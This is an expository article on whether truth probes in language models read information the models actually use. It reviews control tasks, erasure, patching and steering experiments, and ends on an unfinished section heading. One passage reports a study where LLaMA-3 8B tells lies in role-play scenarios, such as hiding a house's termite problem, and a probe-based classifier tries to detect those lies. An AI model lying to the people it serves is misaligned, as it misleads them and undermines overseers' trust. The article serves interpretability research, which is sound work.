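# Do truth and knowledge probes in language models read what drives the models' answers?

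## What probes read, and what it takes to show that a model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. Early probes for language models predicted grammatical properties, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, or whether the subject of a sentence was singular. Researchers now also train probes to separate true statements from false ones, and some of these correctly classify statements that the model itself gets wrong. But a classifier can find a pattern in the activations that plays no part in how the model answers, so this success does not show that the model knows the right answer and fails to give it. Probes in general have this problem, and most of the tests for it come from work on grammar in older and smaller models.

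### Activations, scores and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's current list and the lists at other positions, then adds it to the current list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in BERT, a 2018 model that probing researchers have studied heavily, and several thousand in current open-weight models.

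After the last layer, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. When only two answers matter, such as YES and NO, the difference between their logits, called the logit margin, determines which is more probable. A margin of 1 in favour of YES makes YES about 2.7 times as probable as NO, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

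A linear probe scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers and adding a constant: s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w the weights and b the constant. A score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". The weights define a direction, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along it, which is why people speak of a truth direction. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled statements without altering the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that weren't used to fit it.

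A probe's test score of, say, 87.8 means very little on its own, a problem Belinkov (2021) raises in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. It can be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label, or with the score of a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Probes on random networks do better than one might expect, because even random features of a text carry a good deal of information about it.

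Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the share of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose two true statements score 2.0 and 0.5, two false ones score 1.0 and −1.0, and the probe calls any statement scoring above 0 true. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If we add 10 to every score, the probe calls all four statements true and its accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.5, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does. This makes AUROC useful when the right cut-off for a probe varies between datasets, but it also means that AUROC can't reveal that variation.

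### Decodable and used

As Belinkov points out, developers first train the model for its own task, and a researcher then trains a probe on its activations without changing the model. This procedure doesn't test what the model does with those activations, so high accuracy shows only that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. The model uses the information only if changing it inside the model changes the output in the way the information predicts. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The cats run across the yard". A probe might read "plural" off the activations, but that wouldn't show that plurality makes the model predict "run" instead of "runs".

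Probes can decode information that the model didn't need for its training task. Belinkov describes an experiment he did with Ravichander and Hovy. They built training data in which one linguistic property had the same value in every example. Representing that property doesn't help a model on such data, but probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations.

When a probe succeeds, the information it reads may drive the answer under study, may shape the model's output only under other prompts, or may be decodable without affecting any output. An experiment on one answer cannot distinguish the last two cases, because in both of them changing the information leaves that answer unchanged. To show that the model uses the information elsewhere, a researcher needs a further experiment in which the same change alters some other output.

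### A model with two numbers

The difficulty appears in a toy model with one bit t, which is +1 for true and −1 for false. The model's activation stores t twice, h = (t, t), and its output is the sign of the first number. The second copy has no effect on the output.

A probe that reads only the second number is always right, and so is a probe that weights both numbers equally. No test set can distinguish them, because every activation the model produces is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

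They give different results when someone changes the activation. Adding 2 along the direction of the second-number probe moves a false statement from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1). The probe now reads "true", but the output is still −1. Adding 2 along the equal-weights probe's direction, (1, 1)/√2, instead moves the same statement to roughly (0.41, 0.41). That probe also reads "true", and the output flips to +1. The output changes because the equal-weights direction overlaps with the direction the model uses, (1, 0), even though the two directions are different.

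Adding 2 along (1, −1)/√2 moves the activation from (−1, −1) to about (0.41, −2.41), which flips the output again. But this direction carries no information about t on any input, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both score exactly zero along it. A flip therefore does not prove that the direction encodes the property. One reason is that the push gives the two numbers opposite signs, which no real statement does.

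The toy example can also show how a model may hold information that it uses for one question but not another. Suppose a differently worded question makes the model output the sign of the second number. The second-number probe then reads information that the model uses to answer that question, which we couldn't learn from its answers to the original one.

### Control tasks

Before testing whether a model uses what a probe reads, a researcher has to rule out that the probe learned the task by itself. With enough parameters and training data, a classifier can use memorisation to score highly on almost any representation that keeps the input recognisable.

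Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. They worked with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, and their real task was labelling each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

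A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units kept accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

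Control tasks remain standard advice, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that succeed through sheer capacity. One weakness is that giving each word a random label makes sense for properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the idea to properties of whole sentences. Truth is a property of whole sentences, so researchers have to design a control for the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only detect how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states from the same position.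 All 50 probes at the layers in question beat this control, by an average AUROC gap of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The other weak point is the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By the selectivity measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Activations record which word they came from, which plausibly explains part of the score on random labels.

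Regardless of that dispute, a control task tests only whether information can be decoded, not whether the model uses it. The second-number probe and the equal-weights probe would score alike on any control task.

### Erasure

If a model uses a piece of information, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for this by removing a linguistic property from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicts words.

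They removed the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property and then deletes from every activation the directions the classifier relied on. It trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Repetition is necessary because a single deletion can leave the property encoded in other directions. In the two-number model, deleting only the second number leaves (t, 0) and the output doesn't change, so a researcher who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the model does not use t.

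Deleting directions from a model damages it regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. If random deletion hurts performance about as much as the targeted deletion, they conclude that there is no evidence the model uses the targeted information. As a second control for side effects, they gave the correct label back to the model, retrained its final part, and checked whether performance recovered.

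In the results below, BERT's input includes the word it has to reproduce, so its accuracy starts near 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
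| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse part of speech is a clear case of a property the model uses. Removing it lowers the model's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random removal, and accuracy recovers once the model gets the labels back. A linear probe reads phrase boundaries about 25 points better than guessing, but removing them does no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and the damage from removal were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six data points are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries are enough to show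 that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read.

The result for dependency labels (the grammatical role of each word) deserves more skepticism than the paper gives it. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions to erase the labels, which leaves little information of any kind. In a companion experiment, BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context. Its accuracy was 4.67% after both targeted and random removal, which by the paper's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

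The finding on phrase boundaries is also limited to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using the boundaries before then. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing the boundaries from the last layer lowered its score by about one point. Removing them from the middle layers (5 to 7) did more damage than removing them from other layers. A finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the layer and output tested.

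INLP changes activations more than it needs to, and *LEACE* (2023) found the linear erasure that changes them least. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a label if and only if every class has the same average activation. Erasure needs only the fact that equal averages are sufficient, which has a short proof. A linear predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class average, and for a convex loss (the usual kind in training) the expected loss can be no lower than if every example received its class's average output. If the class averages are equal, that output is the same for every class, so the predictor does no better than one that ignores its input.

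The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects them onto the subspace that correlates with the label, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original activations. In symbols, r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where μ is the average activation, W the rescaling, W⁺ its pseudoinverse and P the projection. Among all linear edits that achieve the goal, this one changes the activations least. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction for a two-valued label such as true or false.

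The same paper also warns anyone who checks an erasure by AUROC that the AUROC need not be 0.5 when true and false statements have the same average score. For example, if every false statement scores 0, three quarters of the true ones score −1 and the rest score 3, both averages are 0. But a true statement outranks a false one only a quarter of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25. Flipping the sign of the score raises it to 0.75.

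*LEACE* reran amnesic probing on BERT, using both INLP and its own method to erase coarse part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the tags, while LEACE needed to remove only 17. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues, who had compared INLP with random removal at each layer, had also found a peak at layer 11 for visible words. Much of INLP's peak at layer 6 therefore probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

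Because LEACE disturbs so little, it can also run at every layer at once. Erasing part of speech this way in LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL, an older and cruder eraser, raised it to 3.24. These results suggest that the model uses part of speech, but SAL alone would have overstated how much the model depends on it.

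Even a perfect linear erasure method removes only what a linear predictor can read, and a network may recover the concept from nonlinear patterns. This seems to happen. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers could read it again, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points below normal when the input words were visible. *LEACE* conjectures that removing a concept so that no nonlinear predictor can read it, without destroying everything else, is intractable in general. So when erasure leaves the output unchanged, the model may still have had the information in another form. A change in the output shows that the erased subspace mattered, but not exactly what it contained. In the two-number model, LEACE sends both activations to (0, 0), so the output loses t entirely, which would seem to support even a probe that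 read the idle copy.

### Swaps and steering

A swap, also called patching or interchange, replaces part of the activations on one input with the same part from another. In the two-number model, copying the first number from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one changes the activation to (1, −1) and flips the output, while copying the second number leaves the output unchanged. Swapping therefore identifies which number this model uses, which could not be determined from accuracy or erasure. In real networks, researchers swap a layer's output, the activations at a single position, or the component along one direction.

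Swaps are appealing largely because the numbers they insert occur on real inputs, although the combination of those numbers with the rest of the run may not. The drawback is that they need closely matched pairs of inputs. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual requirement as two inputs that are identical except for the property being studied. "The boy" and "the boys" come close to that. If the inputs differ in other ways, the swap also transfers any of those differences held in the swapped part, and any of them may have flipped the output.

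Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. It needs no pairs, and a trained probe already provides a direction. But the probe's boundary between the classes may not match the one that matters for the next token. Khorasani and colleagues raise this risk and avoid it by steering along the gradient of the logit margin instead of using a probe.

Their set-up also shows how easily a push can flip the answer. At the final layer, let d be the difference between the rows of the output matrix for YES and NO. A push of length ε in some direction changes the margin between the two answers by ε‖d‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between that direction and d. Almost any direction has some overlap with d, so a large enough push along it, with the right sign, will flip the answer. The shortest push that does this is along d itself, and d need not encode anything about whether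 the statement is true. A steering result therefore needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. It also needs a check that the model still functions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, interpret an effect only while the model's outputs remain well-formed.

### Completeness and selectivity

Erasure, swaps and steering should all be complete and selective, and Canby and colleagues measure both. Completeness is how thoroughly the intervention changed the property it targeted, and selectivity is how far it left other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's scores on real and random labels.) Completeness and selectivity trade off against each other. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains, a more powerful intervention may be more complete but may also change other properties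 more, and then nobody can tell whether the intended change or the side effects moved the output.

To measure completeness and selectivity, Canby and colleagues trained separate "validation" probes on data that the interventions had not used. If an intervention is meant to change a subject from singular to plural, completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and a confident "plural". If it is meant to erase the subject's number, the target is an even split between singular and plural. Selectivity is 1 minus the (rescaled) shift in a validation probe's output for some other property, here the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

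On BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. It scored 1.00 and 0.72, a reliability of 0.83. It also removed nearly all of BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form, which had been 98.6%. For every pair of methods at this layer, setting a property to its other value was more reliable than removing it.

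Some of that gap may come from how the erasures were scored. Every English noun has grammatical number, so the validation probes had no examples resembling an activation with number erased. Canby and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the poor score. I still think that when an erasure leaves the answer unchanged, it is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the targeted information until someone has measured what the erasure removed. The most reliable method also varied with depth in the network. AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12, and nonlinear interventions did better in layers 1 to 9.

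However, validation probes, like other probes, can read a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. In the two-number model, changing the first number from −1 to 1 flips the output, as it should. But a validation probe that reads the second number would score this intervention as a complete failure.

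## The view that models have a truth direction and act on it

Some researchers hold that a language model computes whether a statement is true, represents the result along a direction in its activations, and uses it when producing text. If so, a probe that finds this direction reads something the model uses, and a model that answers wrongly may still represent the right answer. The evidence for this view dates mostly from 2022 to 2024. The first experiments only read activations, and later ones also changed them and measured the effect on the answers.

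### Finding truth without labels

Training a probe normally requires labels, and people can label only statements they can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels by using the logical constraint that the answer to a clear yes-no question can't be both yes and no. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two answers opposite truth values.

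CCS turns each question into a contrast pair of texts. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each. These activations differ partly because the texts end in different words, regardless of which answer is true. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

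A linear probe then scores each normalised activation, and a sigmoid function squeezes the score into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything. To discourage this, the loss also includes the square of the smaller probability, which is lowest when that probability is 0. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first example.

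Swapping the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.9 also gives a loss of 0.05. The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe that scores true texts high from one that scores false texts high. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of both ways of labelling the output and reported the higher figure, so their accuracies use one bit of information from the test labels.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly without worked examples and taking the more probable answer. They adjusted the cut-off so that each of the two answers came up half the time. One model, T0, had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages. On the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a supervised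 probe. Most of the gain over prompting came from one model, T5, where CCS scored 71.5% and prompting 58.8%. Without T5, the average gain is under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than prompting.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting questions with absurd answers before the real one (for example, that telescopes work by eye beams). For UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, accuracy from prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while accuracy from CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have held the right answer and failed to give it. But the prefix changed the other models' accuracy by only about three points or less, and a prefix with correct answers had similar effects. The drop may therefore come from the prompt's unusual format rather than from the falsehoods in it.

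UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS withstood the misleading prefix when applied to the encoder, but when applied to the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. We would expect this if the encoder computed the answer and the decoder failed to use it, but also if the decoder never used what CCS reads in the encoder.

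Burns and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their CCS results can't show whether models use the direction that CCS finds. They did give evidence that CCS doesn't merely recover the model's output. In one test on product reviews, they used DeBERTa in a format where its output was not very informative, and CCS scored 93.7% against 71.6% for a method based on that output. CCS probes also transferred between datasets, and those trained only on product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets. They infer from this transfer that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, which is a claim about what can be decoded from the activations.

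The claim needs some care even as a claim about decoding. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J and found that probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The free choice of labelling helps random probes too, so 50% is the wrong baseline. Roger then trained a series of CCS probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. Similarly, either number alone is a perfect probe in the two-number model of the previous section. Defenders of CCS replied that the 20 probes may all sort statements in the same way and so be one feature, but they agreed that nobody knows whether that feature is the model's belief. Researchers later proved that arbitrary features can also satisfy the CCS loss.

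### Making a model treat false statements as true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did change activations. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using statements simple enough that the models very likely knew whether they were true. One dataset had statements about which country a city is in ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another had translations of Spanish words, and two had number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than"). They also made negated versions of the city and translation statements.

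The negated statements help separate truth from plausibility. A language model computes how probable a text is, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2 70B gives it was 0.95 for the translations and −0.89 for the negated translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model gives the highest probability is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark added a dataset called "likely", which contains text without factual claims that ends in either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token. Probes trained on it did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the activations hold information about truth beyond plausibility.

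Marks and Tegmark tested where the models might store a statement's truth by copying activations from one run to another. The prompt showed two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for the model to label. They ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Three groups of activations shifted the 13B model's answer towards TRUE: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt. The activations at the end of the prompt already encode the answer. Marks and Tegmark suppose that the model stores the statement's truth in the group at the end of the statement.

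They trained probes on those activations in several ways. The usual method, logistic regression, fits the weights that best separate the two labels. If some other feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. This helps it classify statements, but the direction may no longer be the one along which the model represents truth. As an alternative, they subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. They call this a mass-mean probe, and it needs no optimisation.

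For the intervention they added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled every push so that, by that probe's own score, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. All the tests used Spanish translations, including those of probes trained on cities or numbers. The measure starts from D, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements, the normalised effect is

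(D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones. A push that raises D for false statements to +0.42 has an effect of (0.42 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
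|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
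| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Pushing along the mass-mean direction from the city statements nearly reverses the 13B model's labels for Spanish words. This result is hard to explain by anything specific to cities and is the best single result for the view that models act on a truth direction. The logistic regression and CCS probes classify the translations about as accurately as the mass-mean probe, but pushing along their directions has much less effect in the 13B model, so researchers can't tell from accuracy which direction affects the output.

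The way Marks and Tegmark scaled the pushes probably explains some of this gap. For the mass-mean probe, the scaling gives the whole vector μ⁺ − μ⁻. For any other probe trained on the same data, it gives only the projection of that vector onto the probe's direction, which is shorter. Adding the whole vector to the false statements also makes their average activation equal to that of the true ones. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear predictor can then beat a constant guess at telling the two groups apart. So the mass-mean push transfers every average difference between true and false statements in the training data, whether or not it has to do with truth.

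The "likely" rows complicate this view, because a direction from text that makes no factual claims moved the 13B model 70% of the way from FALSE to TRUE. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and probability nearly coincide in the translation statements, though they list the result among their open questions. If they are right, the experiment can't fully separate a push towards "true" from a push towards "plausible". Testing on the negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would have separated the two. The comparison also lacks a control with random directions of the same length.

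### Steering free-form answers

Language models are rarely asked to label statements TRUE or FALSE. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a similar push would make a model's ordinary answers more truthful. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, written so that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

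Their intervention acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from other tokens and add the result to the residual stream. They paired each question with several true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in total, and trained a separate probe on the output of every head in LLaMA 7B. Many probes scored near chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Always guessing "false" would score about 56%, since the false answers outnumber the true ones. They intervened only on the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.

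For each selected head, they took a direction θ, which in most experiments was the difference between the average true and average false activations. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. At every token the model generates, the intervention adds ασθ to the head's output, where α sets the strength. In the results table below, "Truthful" is the percentage of answers that a separate model judged true. Since a model could get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment", TruthfulQA's main metric multiplies this percentage by the share of informative answers. The multiple-choice column shows how often the model gave a true answer the highest probability among the candidates.

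| Model and direction | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no shift | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Random direction | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| CCS direction | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca, no shift | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca, difference of means | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
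| Vicuna, no shift | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna, difference of means | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Even shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions hardly changed LLaMA's answers, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the heads. The direction given by the probe's weights, which best separates true from false answers, again had much less effect than the difference of means. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

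The shift is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers. If the shifted model replaces a myth with a fact, the fact must come from the model itself. This is a good argument that LLaMA had some knowledge it was not expressing. When asked about smashing a mirror, it first predicted seven years of bad luck, and after the shift it said that the pieces would break.

But some of the improved answers don't involve a fact, such as "I have no comment" or "There is no single answer to this question", and a model can produce these by becoming more cautious. The multiple-choice results also fit this explanation. The shift doubled Alpaca's truthfulness on free answers, but the share of multiple-choice questions where it ranked a true answer first rose by only about four points. We might expect a larger gain if the shift mainly brought out stored facts.

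As α grows, the model answers "I have no comment" more often, and beyond some point the combined score falls. With the shift, Vicuna's share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, judging by the combined score divided by the truthfulness score, and its prediction loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36. The shift improved LLaMA 7B's results on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. But when both methods drew on 5% of the questions, showing LLaMA 7B worked examples gave a combined score of 49.5, compared with 43.5 for the shift.

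Li and colleagues also report a 40-point gap between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of the answers LLaMA 7B generates. They treat this gap as a measure of what the model knows but doesn't express. But the two accuracies come from different tasks. The probe assigns one of two labels to a finished answer, after training on labelled answers from the same benchmark, while the model has to generate the answer itself. People also find it easier to recognise a right answer than to come up with one, so part of the gap would remain even if the model expressed everything it knew.

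### Truth and negation

A direction that represents truth should work whatever the grammar of the sentence. Early truth probes failed this test: trained on affirmative statements, they did badly on the same statements with "not" in them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure without giving up the idea of a truth direction. They propose that the activations of true and false statements separate along two directions. A general truth direction t_G points from false to true for all statements. A polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. In their model, the activation of a statement is approximately

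μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated.

Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles and have length 1. Leaving out μ, a true affirmative statement is at (1, 1), a false affirmative one at (−1, −1), a true negated one at (1, −1) and a false negated one at (−1, 1). A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 1). It scores true affirmative statements 2 and false ones −2, but it scores all negated statements 0. A probe along t_G classifies all four kinds correctly. More generally, the affirmative probe separates true from false negated statements by 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²), so it ranks the true ones higher if t_G is longer than t_P and lower if t_G is shorter.

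Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in LLaMA-3 8B from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements on six topics. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated them when statements were joined with "and" or "or" or translated into German, although the data used to estimate it included no such statements. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

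The name "universal" is too strong. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements only and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1 70B. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold. In terms of the formula above, t_G seems to become longer relative to t_P as models become more capable. Marks and Tegmark also found more general truth directions in larger models. To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves, Bao and colleagues tested a copy of Llama-3.1 8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

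Bürger and colleagues also tested whether their classifier could catch lies. They gave LLaMA-3 8B role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem, and sorted its replies by hand. The classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, correctly labelled 93.8% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. In these scenarios the prompt gives the relevant fact, so the classifier only has to detect a reply that contradicts the prompt. It might also detect that the prompt contains a reason to lie. It was still right 82% of the time on honest replies to such prompts, but there were only six of these replies.

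They did not test whether the model uses the two directions, and they list interventions on them as future work. After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Some information that correlates with truth on a single topic therefore lies outside both directions. This could complicate an experiment that erases the general direction, because the model could still use that information.

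### From a push to ordinary use

Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly, and that the mass-mean direction is causally involved in the models' outputs. More cautiously, Li and colleagues suggest that training on text gives a model a representation of what is true in the world, even when its answers are false. They don't claim to understand what their shift does inside the model.

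There is also a theoretical reason to expect a model to use such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a longer period learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its loss on the text that followed. The encoding can lower the loss only if the model's predictions depend on it, so the model does use it in this setting. It helps the model predict the text that follows a statement, but this doesn't show that a model uses the same encoding to decide what to answer in the first place.

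The interventions are more direct evidence, but they only show that a model's answer changes when someone pushes its activations along a direction. The model could still normally take its answer from somewhere else. The size of the push also matters. Marks and Tegmark used a push about as large as the average difference between true and false statements in their training data, so it resembles a change that occurs naturally. Li and colleagues shifted activations by 15 to 20 standard deviations, far outside the range the heads normally produce, so their results are much weaker evidence of how the model usually works.

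Even a push of natural size can mislead about what the model ordinarily relies on. In the 70B model, swaps indicated that the end of a statement holds a summary of it for the city statements but not for the Spanish translations. Yet pushes at the end of the translation statements turned TRUE into FALSE almost completely, so the model seems able to respond to a signal in a place where it doesn't usually put one. The swaps don't isolate the truth direction either, because they replace whole activations, including everything else that differs between Toronto and Chicago. To show ordinary reliance, a researcher would have to swap only the component along the truth direction, or erase it and find that the model gets worse at telling true from false. Later work tested this with steering and ablation and found that a readable truth direction does not always affect the answer.

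## The view that models know more facts than they state

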